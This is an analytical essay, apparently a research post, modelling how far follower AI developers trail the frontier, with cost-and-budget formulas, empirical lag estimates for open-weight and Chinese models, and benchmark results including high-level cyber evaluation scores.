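The lag changes much less than A does. For the 12-month lag in the second row to halve, the cost would have to fall 100× a year instead of 10×. The lag also changes much less than the budget gap does. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

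Budget growth can bring a follower to an old capability level even if methods never improve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab's compute quadruples every year, and the lab normally puts half of it into capability research. A lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute. The formula also gives a lag of one year when A = 1, B = 4 and f = 1/4.

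### A fixed delay sets a floor

So far, the follower has a finished model on the day it can afford one. In practice it also needs time to plan and run the training. If this takes d years and starts only when the follower can pay for the run, then

lag = d + ln(1/f) / (ln A + ln B).

Adding the three months of Epoch AI's example training run to the fixed-budget column raises the lag from 12 months to 15 if costs fall 10× a year, and from 7 months to 10 if they fall 60× a year. The lag cannot drop below three months, however fast costs fall. A follower with as much money as the leader would also be three months behind.

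The delay is longer if the follower has to buy chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes roughly half a year, and Meta waited six months for a 10,000-chip expansion of one cluster. A follower that ordered its chips only after seeing the leader's model, then trained for three months, would be at least nine months behind. It could shorten this lag by ordering early, or by planning the run while it waited for the cost to fall.

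Adding the whole training time can also count some of it twice. Researchers usually date models by their release, so the trends behind A already include the time developers spent on training. The formula should include the full three months if the follower can't start until the leader releases its model, for example because it wants to train on that model's outputs.

### Cheaper replication with a constant lag

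Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a new capability level one January, $300 million on the next level a year later, and $900 million on the one after that the following January. Each January, the follower's budget is a tenth of the leader's. The cost of reaching any given level falls tenfold a year.

| Level | Leader's cost | Follower's cost, eight months later | Cost two years after the leader |
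|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 million | $21 million | $1 million |
| Year 2 | $300 million | $63 million | $3 million |
| Year 3 | $900 million | $189 million | $9 million |

After two years, anyone satisfied with the first level can replicate it for 1% of the original cost. But the follower reaches each new level eight months after the leader, and has to triple its spending each year to keep the lag from growing. As long as A, B and f are constant, the lag stays the same even though replicating any given level gets cheaper every year.

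The lag shrinks only if something in the formula changes. If the cost keeps falling at the same rate, the lag stays the same, so the fall has to speed up to shorten it. Doubling A from 10 to 20 would cut the eight-month lag to a little under seven months. Doubling the follower's share of the leader's budget from a tenth to a fifth would cut it to under six. A follower whose budget grows faster than the leader's reaches each level sooner and starts the next one with a larger share. The only other way to reduce the lag is to shorten the fixed delay.

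Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reach a similar result without quantifying the rates. In their model, performance depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how well algorithms use it. An improvement in either has an access effect, which lets developers with less money reach an existing level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer get better performance for the same money. Large investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread to developers with less money.

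There is an exception when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain. In such a field, the follower catches up when it reaches the last useful level, after the usual lag.

The formula also helps explain why a lag might stay steady in practice. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tentatively suggests that American and Chinese companies' capabilities have stayed about equally far apart because the gap in their compute has not changed much. A steady compute gap corresponds to a constant f. However, the evidence on compute is mixed, because the gap in training compute has grown somewhat and there is too little data on total budgets.

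### When the leader's spending grows faster

The fraction f stays constant only if both budgets grow at the same rate. If the leader's budget grows faster, f is smaller at each new level and the follower has to wait longer.

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) is the closest published counterpart to this model. Scharre assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months and that the performance a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together, these cut the cost of a given capability by about 3.7× a year. Scharre also projected that the cost of training a frontier model would initially double about every ten months. Putting these figures into the formula gives the lags for a follower with a fixed budget of $30 million and for one that always has a tenth of the leader's budget.

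| Frontier model of | Projected training cost | Lag with a fixed $30 million | Lag with a tenth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2024 | $300 million | 21 months | 13 months |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 36 months | 13 months |

The follower with the fixed budget falls further behind, although each of these models soon becomes cheap. Scharre projected that matching the $1.5 billion model would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. Those rates are now out of date. If the dollar cost falls about 15× a year, as more recent estimates suggest, the 36-month lag shrinks to about 17 months, but the lag still grows from one generation to the next.

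*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8× a year and hardware that improves 1.4× a year. It argues that the cheap model ends up almost as good as the expensive one.

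It measures performance by loss, which falls more and more slowly as compute grows:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is now the training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. On these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and then shrinks to 0.09 after ten. The lag grows the whole time. The cheap model is 1.6 years behind when the difference peaks, and 4.8 years behind after ten years. The two models converge in loss because the richer developer's extra compute buys less and less improvement, not because the poorer one is catching up in time.

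Whether this counts as convergence depends on the measure. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, so the gap between these two developers would widen steadily. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data. They also point out that a small advantage can decide a contest between two systems. The lag is the more useful measure for judging how long a new capability stays exclusive.

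### Followers that lack the best methods

The formula assumes that the follower can use the methods behind the falling cost. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, relax this assumption by multiplying the best efficiency available anywhere by each company's ability to absorb research. The same adjustment works for the lag. If a follower's training runs are only a third as efficient as the best ones, a tenth of the leader's budget has the effect of a thirtieth. If costs fall 10× a year and the follower's budget stays fixed, the lag rises from 12 months to 18.

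That assumes the follower always stays at a third of the best efficiency. If it also misses part of each year's improvement, A itself is lower. Mertens and colleagues measured a 50-fold saving with company-specific methods and a 7.5-fold saving without them, which amount to about 5× and 2.3× a year. A follower with a fixed tenth of the leader's budget would be 17 months behind at 5× a year and 33 months behind at 2.3×.

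Distillation shortens the lag. If training on the leader's outputs cuts the compute needed fourfold, a tenth of the leader's budget is enough to do what would otherwise take four-tenths, and the 12-month lag falls to about five months before adding any fixed delay. This holds only if A excludes distillation, and several estimates of A already include distilled models. The reduction also happens only once, so a follower that saves fourfold on every new capability level stays about five months behind.

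The formula also uses the same A no matter how far behind the follower is, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower can absorb more from the leader when the gap is wide.

### Small budgets and minimum scale

A single value of A also leaves out improvements that depend on scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence on pre-training as showing progress of about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. A follower with a budget fixed at a tenth of the leader's would lag by 30 months at 2.5× but 68 months at 1.5×.

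A and B may therefore be connected. Training compute for notable models grows about 4.1× a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, and this growth may explain much of the measured progress in algorithms. A follower whose compute does not grow would then have a lower A as well as a B of 1, so the fixed-budget column in the first table would be too optimistic. This would matter most to university groups and small companies.

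Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a level has a minimum scale. In their formula,

capability = min(E, T) × T

where E is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Better methods help only while T is larger than E. After that, nothing but more compute will improve the model.

Suppose a leader reaches a capability of 10,000 with methods of quality 10 and 1,000 units of compute. If methods improve tenfold over the next year, 100 units are enough. Further improvements don't reduce the compute needed, because 100 × 100 already uses the least compute that gives 10,000. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up after a year, as in the basic model. A follower with a hundredth never catches up if its compute stays fixed. If its compute triples every year, it catches up after 25 months, when it has grown from 10 units to 100. It would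 have taken 16 months if the compute needed had kept falling at the same rate.

Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that growing compute may have led researchers to methods that favour large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A long shortage of compute could therefore raise A for the developers that face it.

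### Matching money with money

The budget and the cost must also be in the same unit. If the compute required falls 10× a year and chip price-performance rises 49% a year, the dollar cost falls 14.9× a year. A follower whose budget is fixed at a tenth of the leader's dollars then waits about 10 months instead of 12. If chip rents instead rise 60% in a year, as they did in 2026, the dollar cost falls only 6.25× and the wait is 15 months.

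This calculation can easily count better chips twice. A follower whose spending doubles each year can buy 2.98 times as much compute each year, because chips also improve. Combining 2.98 with the 10× fall in required compute, or 2 with the 14.9× fall in cost, gives a lag of about eight months. Combining 2.98 with 14.9 gives about seven, which is too short because both figures include better chips. The two budgets must also cover the same expenses. Comparing the follower's whole research budget with the cost of the leader's final training run makes f too large.

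Equal budgets can also buy very different amounts of compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's money that pays seven times as much per operation, as buyers of Nvidia's H20 did, has only a seventieth of the leader's compute. If the cost of replication falls 10× a year, the follower's lag is 22 months, compared with 12 if it paid the same price as the leader.

Scharre estimated that export controls, if they worked perfectly, could make training about ten times as expensive for restricted developers by 2027, and concluded that those developers could match old frontier models after two to three years. With Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, the formula gives a lag of 2.3 years for a restricted developer that can spend as much as the leader did. If progress were 10× a year, the lag would be one year.

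Some of Scharre's cost figures for these developers look too low. Their cost to train a given model falls from over $10 billion in 2026 to around $50 million by 2030, supposedly through better algorithms alone. But halving every 8.4 months reduces a cost only about 52-fold in four years, to roughly $190 million. The $50 million figure matches a calculation that also includes four years of better chips, which the restricted developers are supposed to be unable to buy.

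## Whether the follower lag has shrunk

If the follower's budget remains the same share of the leader's and costs keep falling at the same yearly rate, the formula gives a constant lag, however cheap old capabilities become. Public release dates and test scores for open-weight and Chinese models make it possible to check this. The two groups largely overlap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

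In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average since January 2023. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, the average was four months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest figures, which measure individual models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time.

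| Followers | Date | Index | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Open-weight models, average | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Chinese models, average | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Progress Index | 71 days |
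| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Progress Index | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Progress Index | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Progress Index | 175 days |

The range in the first row is a 90% interval, while the range for Chinese models runs from the shortest lag to the longest. Raschka's figures show each model's lag on the day its weights became public. The lag then grows until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December, and EconoTimes mistook that figure for the time Moonshot had needed to catch up.

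### How researchers compute a lag

A follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly, so the lag depends on which leading model counts as the match. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is five months from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight from GPT-5. Raschka counts from the first model that scored at least as high as the follower, which gives the shorter lag. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the leaders' and followers' scores, which avoids choosing a match but can hide a sudden jump.

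The estimated lag also depends on how statistical ties are treated. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, so it could be some points behind and still count. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average capability gap over the same period was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, which also suggests that four months understates the lag.

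Scores also change after publication, because each new result can shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Fable 5.1 has 164 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The frontier has been rising by roughly a point a month, so a two-point difference can change the estimated lag by about two months.

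These lags all measure the time since a leading model reached the follower's score, so they ignore how far ahead the newest model is. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index was 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the leader was Fable 5.2, at 368. The lag would still have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400.

A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It is longer than the backward-looking lag if the leader is improving faster than the follower, and shorter if the follower is improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. At those rates, closed models were at the open models' present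 level 4.4 months ago, but open models will need only about three months to reach the closed models' present level.

For Kimi K3, the lag was longer looking forwards than backwards. Using trend lines for each country, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones looking backwards. Looking forwards, the Chinese trend would not reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

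### The trend depends on the starting date

The lag has shrunk since GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first open-weight model to match it, DeepSeek-V2, came about 14 months later. Two months after that, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. On Epoch AI's index, the gap closed and did not reopen until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

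The lag has shown no steady trend since mid-2024. DeepSeek-R1 was about four months behind in January 2025. At the end of that year, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Kimi K3 brought the lag back down to about five months on Epoch AI's index. In Raschka's data, the lag at release was 71 days for the Llama model in 2024 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro more than two years later.

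Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag for open-weight models, three months in 2025 and four in 2026, do not establish that the lag grew. The second estimate is well within the uncertainty of the first, and Epoch AI averaged over capability levels in 2025 but over days in 2026.

The capability gap has also widened and narrowed. It averaged 7 points in Epoch AI's first analysis and 8 in the second, and Mozilla put it at 5 on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. If open models had not improved, that release alone would have widened the gap to about 9 points. Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of the trend, including the widely reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models trailed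 by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), makes the best case that the lag has shrunk. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each, arguing that every benchmark belongs to a particular period. It finds that the time open models took to match the first closed model of each era halved from one era to the next.

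This result fits how quickly followers reproduced reasoning models. But three eras provide only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and tests partly by judgement. They also timed only the first closed model of each era, leaving out later ones that followers also had to match. They describe a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new idea and the others then work out how to copy it, which would always make followers look closest just before the next jump.

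One forecast that the lag would vanish has already failed. Lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to them that would reach zero on that date. On the day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index and 11 to 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index.

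Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start, because the average lag across 18 Artificial Analysis measures was almost flat at just under five months. Open models' lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other measures. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show the lag shrinking even if it is stable elsewhere.

Mozilla's task-length estimates, by contrast, suggest that the lag is shrinking. If task length keeps doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, each doubling shortens the lag by 1.6 months. These rates come from a simplified calculation, and one strong closed release could change them considerably.

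The lag on broad indices fell sharply between early 2023 and mid-2024. Since then it has moved between about two and eight months with no clear trend, while the compute needed to replicate a fixed capability has fallen about tenfold a year.

### Lags shorter than the formula predicts

The formula explains why the lag can be stable, but it has more trouble with how short the lag is. Rearranging it gives the combined yearly improvement in costs and budgets that a given lag requires:

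A·B = (1/f)^(12 / lag in months)

where, as before, A is the yearly fall in cost, B the yearly growth of the follower's budget and f its share of the leader's budget.

| Observed lag | Needed with a tenth of the leader's compute | Needed with a third of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000× | 81× |
| 4 months | 1,000× | 27× |
| 6 months | 100× | 9× |
| 7 months | 50× | 7× |

If costs fall tenfold and budgets triple each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about eight months behind, and a follower with a third should be about four months behind. The average lag of four months for open-weight models therefore fits a follower with a third of the leader's compute, and the average of seven months for Chinese models fits one with a seventh.

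Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, an eleventh of its estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Moonshot released it 173 days after GPT-5, and its score of 148.2 was within the margin of error of GPT-5's 150. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, an elevenfold reduction should take almost 13 months. A reduction that large in 173 days implies a rate of about 170× a year.

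That rate is far above the defensible range of 3× to 50×, but it depends heavily on the compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative. If OpenAI used half as much compute, the rate would drop to about 39× a year. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6, which scored higher, came out more than eight months after GPT-5. The result still conflicts with the formula, but by less than the thousandfold figure in the table suggests.

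### Why the lags are so short

One possible explanation is that the gap in training runs is smaller than the gap in total budgets. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's over a year. For a follower with a twenty-third of the leader's compute to be four months behind, falling costs and growing budgets would need to produce a combined gain of about 12,000× a year. The gap between the final training runs for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is elevenfold, about half the gap in research compute, which removes much of the discrepancy.

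It cannot remove all of it, because an elevenfold gap is still large and the followers' training runs were not growing quickly. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, and Kimi K2.5, the leading one 13 months later, took less than twice that. If training compute only doubles each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be nine months behind, not eight. OpenAI's decision to use less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 helped the followers, but the estimate for GPT-5 already reflects that.

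Distillation could account for most of the rest. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes it four times as efficient, it has a 2.5-fold gap to close. Closing that gap in four months takes a combined improvement of only about 16× a year, which is achievable with a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed, combined with slow growth in training runs. But the fourfold saving is a rough estimate, and the tenfold figure may already include part of that saving.

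The timing of the followers' progress is only weak evidence that distillation helped them. According to scaling01, Chinese models have gained on American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since about August to October 2025, even though American companies had more compute and better models to help with research. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but scaling01 lists other possible explanations, including the ease of following a known direction and a focus on the two Chinese companies that improved fastest. Epoch AI's index does not show the same catch-up, which suggests that the followers improved most at the skills the Artificial Analysis index tests, whether through distillation or their own reinforcement learning.

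The choice of benchmarks affects the measured lag. Kimi K3's lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about three months on the Progress Index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. The differences are partly due to method, but scaling01 also points out that agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Moonshot's own results for K3 were also selective. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, 24 tested vision or agentic skills, and none tested long inputs or serious mathematics.

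The measured lag would also shrink if followers tuned their models more heavily to public tests. The frontier rises about a point a month, so two points gained this way would take about two months off the lag. But tuning can't explain all of K3's success, because Moonshot AI's model came second only to Fable 5 on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private. Open-weight models also trail by six to seven months in cyber security, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

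Delayed releases shorten the measured lag because researchers count from a model's public release rather than from when its developer first had it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Amazon's Ergo matched it 175 days later. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable as Fable 5, since 24 February. The lag is 280 days if counted from that date, and 238 days if counted from 7 April, when selected outside organisations got access.

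Followers also finish their models some time before releasing them, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between their delay and the leaders'. That difference may have grown in 2026. American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones do, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true lag.

scaling01 was only partly right in suggesting in July that followers would no longer appear to be catching up once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The new models raised the frontier on Epoch AI's index, but Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index 64 days after its release. Labs' holding back models can explain some of the short lags in the first half of 2026, but it is a poor explanation for the 64-day lag unless Anthropic had also held back Fable 5.1 for several months.

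Distillation and the smaller gap in training runs probably explain more of the short lag than benchmark choice and delayed releases do, because they can account for a several-fold difference in effective compute. Benchmark choice and delayed releases each change the measured lag by a few months. For a follower that has to match the leader's score outright, six months is a better estimate of the recent lag than four. Adding the two months between Anthropic's first outside release of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 would bring the estimate to eight months, which is what the formula gives for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. That agreement is partly luck, since few models have had such a long delay and the compute shares are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

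## Capabilities that are hard to replicate cheaply

A lag of four to six months on a broad index is an average, and followers are further behind in some skills than in others. The evidence for longer lags comes mainly from tests with secret questions, from software attacks, and from long tasks that a model has to finish alone.

### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine tests whose questions anyone can download, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are kept private. The analysis divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Across about 110 such comparisons,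 the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

This method gives longer lags than looking only at a follower's best score. Suppose a new model raises the open-weight record from 40% to 60%, and closed models had passed 45% ten months earlier and 60% five months earlier. The analysts would count both the ten-month and five-month lags, while a comparison of best scores would count only the five-month lag. But they treated public and private tests alike, so the method does not explain the difference in lag between them.

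The most likely explanation is that followers benefit more from leaked questions and benchmark tuning on the public tests. Other causes may contribute. Owners of private tests often run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Owners also tend to test more closed models, which gives those models more chances of a lucky result. Some private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that access could make closed models look better than they are.

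*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with closed models on the same benchmarks. CAISI found that this follower's results varied widely between tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
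| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

Secrecy cannot fully explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. The mathematics and science tests are so easy for current models that they could hardly reveal a difference. Still, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

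Other tests of unfamiliar or specialised work also show long lags. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was reliably good enough, but that closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Followers do not always do badly when the questions are secret, however. K3 came second to Fable 5 on the private test of office work.

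### Cyber security

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

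| Test | Follower | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

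The lag in the last row is longer partly because of when Epoch AI measured it. AISI counted up to the release of the open-weight model, but Epoch AI counted up to October 2026, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If Epoch AI had counted up to the announcement, the lag would be four to five months. Epoch AI also warns that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

Cyber security capabilities as a whole are not especially hard to replicate, despite these figures. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be four months behind in cyber security and six months behind overall, where its performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber security has shrunk.

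The large gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is in turning a known flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder reported. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

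Z.ai soon narrowed that difference, according to its own August results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5%) but lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). GLM-5.2 had scored about 24% in the institutes' July test. If the two sets of results are comparable, Z.ai closed more than half of the difference in two months.

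### How long tasks magnify small differences

A model that works alone for hours has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing n steps is

P = p^n.

A model that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 13% of 200-step jobs (0.99^200), while one that succeeds at 99.9% finishes 82%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, though the second is about six times as likely to finish a job.

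A model can gain as much from correcting its mistakes as from avoiding them. If the weaker model learned to catch and fix nine in ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and it would finish as many jobs as the stronger one. A follower can therefore improve very quickly at long tasks without becoming much better at any single step.

The assumption that a model is equally likely to make a mistake in every minute of a task fits some measurements fairly well. METR estimated that a November 2025 version of Kimi K2 could complete half of tasks that take humans 58 minutes. Under this assumption, it should complete 80% of tasks that take 58 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about the same level in February 2025, so K2 was around nine months behind.

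METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work alone about as well as frontier models from late 2024. CAISI placed Kimi K2 Thinking below even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks. More recent independent measurements of open-weight models on long tasks are scarce. Good tests are also becoming harder to build, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

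The network attack is one example. In July, K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Some steps are much harder than others, but if they were all equally hard, one success in ten would mean that K3 got each step right 93% of the time, and seven in ten would mean about 99%. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long plan.

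Errors that compound over long tasks widen the gap between a leader and a follower, but they don't make it permanent. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can finish tasks about ten times as long. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates for software work, a follower needs about 13 months to make up a factor of ten. The actual gap is probably much smaller. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. At that ratio, if the leader finished 82% of 200-step jobs, the follower would finish 71%.

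### Facts and practice

Small models have trouble storing facts, which is probably why the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept more of its ability in mathematics than in science. GLM-5.2 similarly scored 99.2% on a mathematics competition but was about ten percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many subjects, according to The Decoder. That exam also requires reasoning, so missing facts may explain only part of the gap.

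A follower can store more facts by building a larger model, but this is expensive. If the model needs three times as many parameters and the training text grows in proportion, training takes nine times as much compute. That cancels nearly a year of catch-up progress at 10× a year. Moonshot accepted this kind of expense with K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A small model can also look facts up, but it may fail to do so when it needs to. Limited knowledge is therefore a lasting handicap for small models, though a follower that can afford large ones can overcome it by spending more.

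Model size matters less than practice for skills that models learn by reinforcement learning. To provide that practice, a developer needs thousands of environments, each with a task, the software to attempt it in and a grader that the model cannot fool. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that a follower cannot simply distil these environments, the systems that run them or the methods for combining them.

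But a follower can buy environments. Lambert hears that American data companies are selling to Chinese developers, and the sales may include some of the environments that American labs use. The size of this trade is very uncertain. If it is large, a lab keeps each new skill to itself only until its supplier sells the environment to another developer.

Recent Chinese models show how far a follower can get with more post-training alone. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to more post-training, with more environments and more varied tasks. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 in the same way, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Kimi's technical blog reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents, of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot chose which results to publish,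 and public tests usually show followers at their best. Even so, the expense of post-training seems to have delayed these two companies by months at most in the skills they chose to work on.

Followers lag in some areas partly because they choose which capabilities to pursue. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol, whose developers have to satisfy large businesses with many different uses. The flagship GLM models cannot process images. Each training environment is affordable, but a follower that wants to match the leader everywhere has to pay for all of them, including those for specialist work that few customers need.

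### Users and computing power

Companies with many customers see what people ask for, where the model fails and how users correct it. Nobody sells a complete record of this kind, though a company can buy the business that holds it, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Open-weight developers are at a particular disadvantage because they get no data from people who run their models on their own machines. AISI lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights for users.

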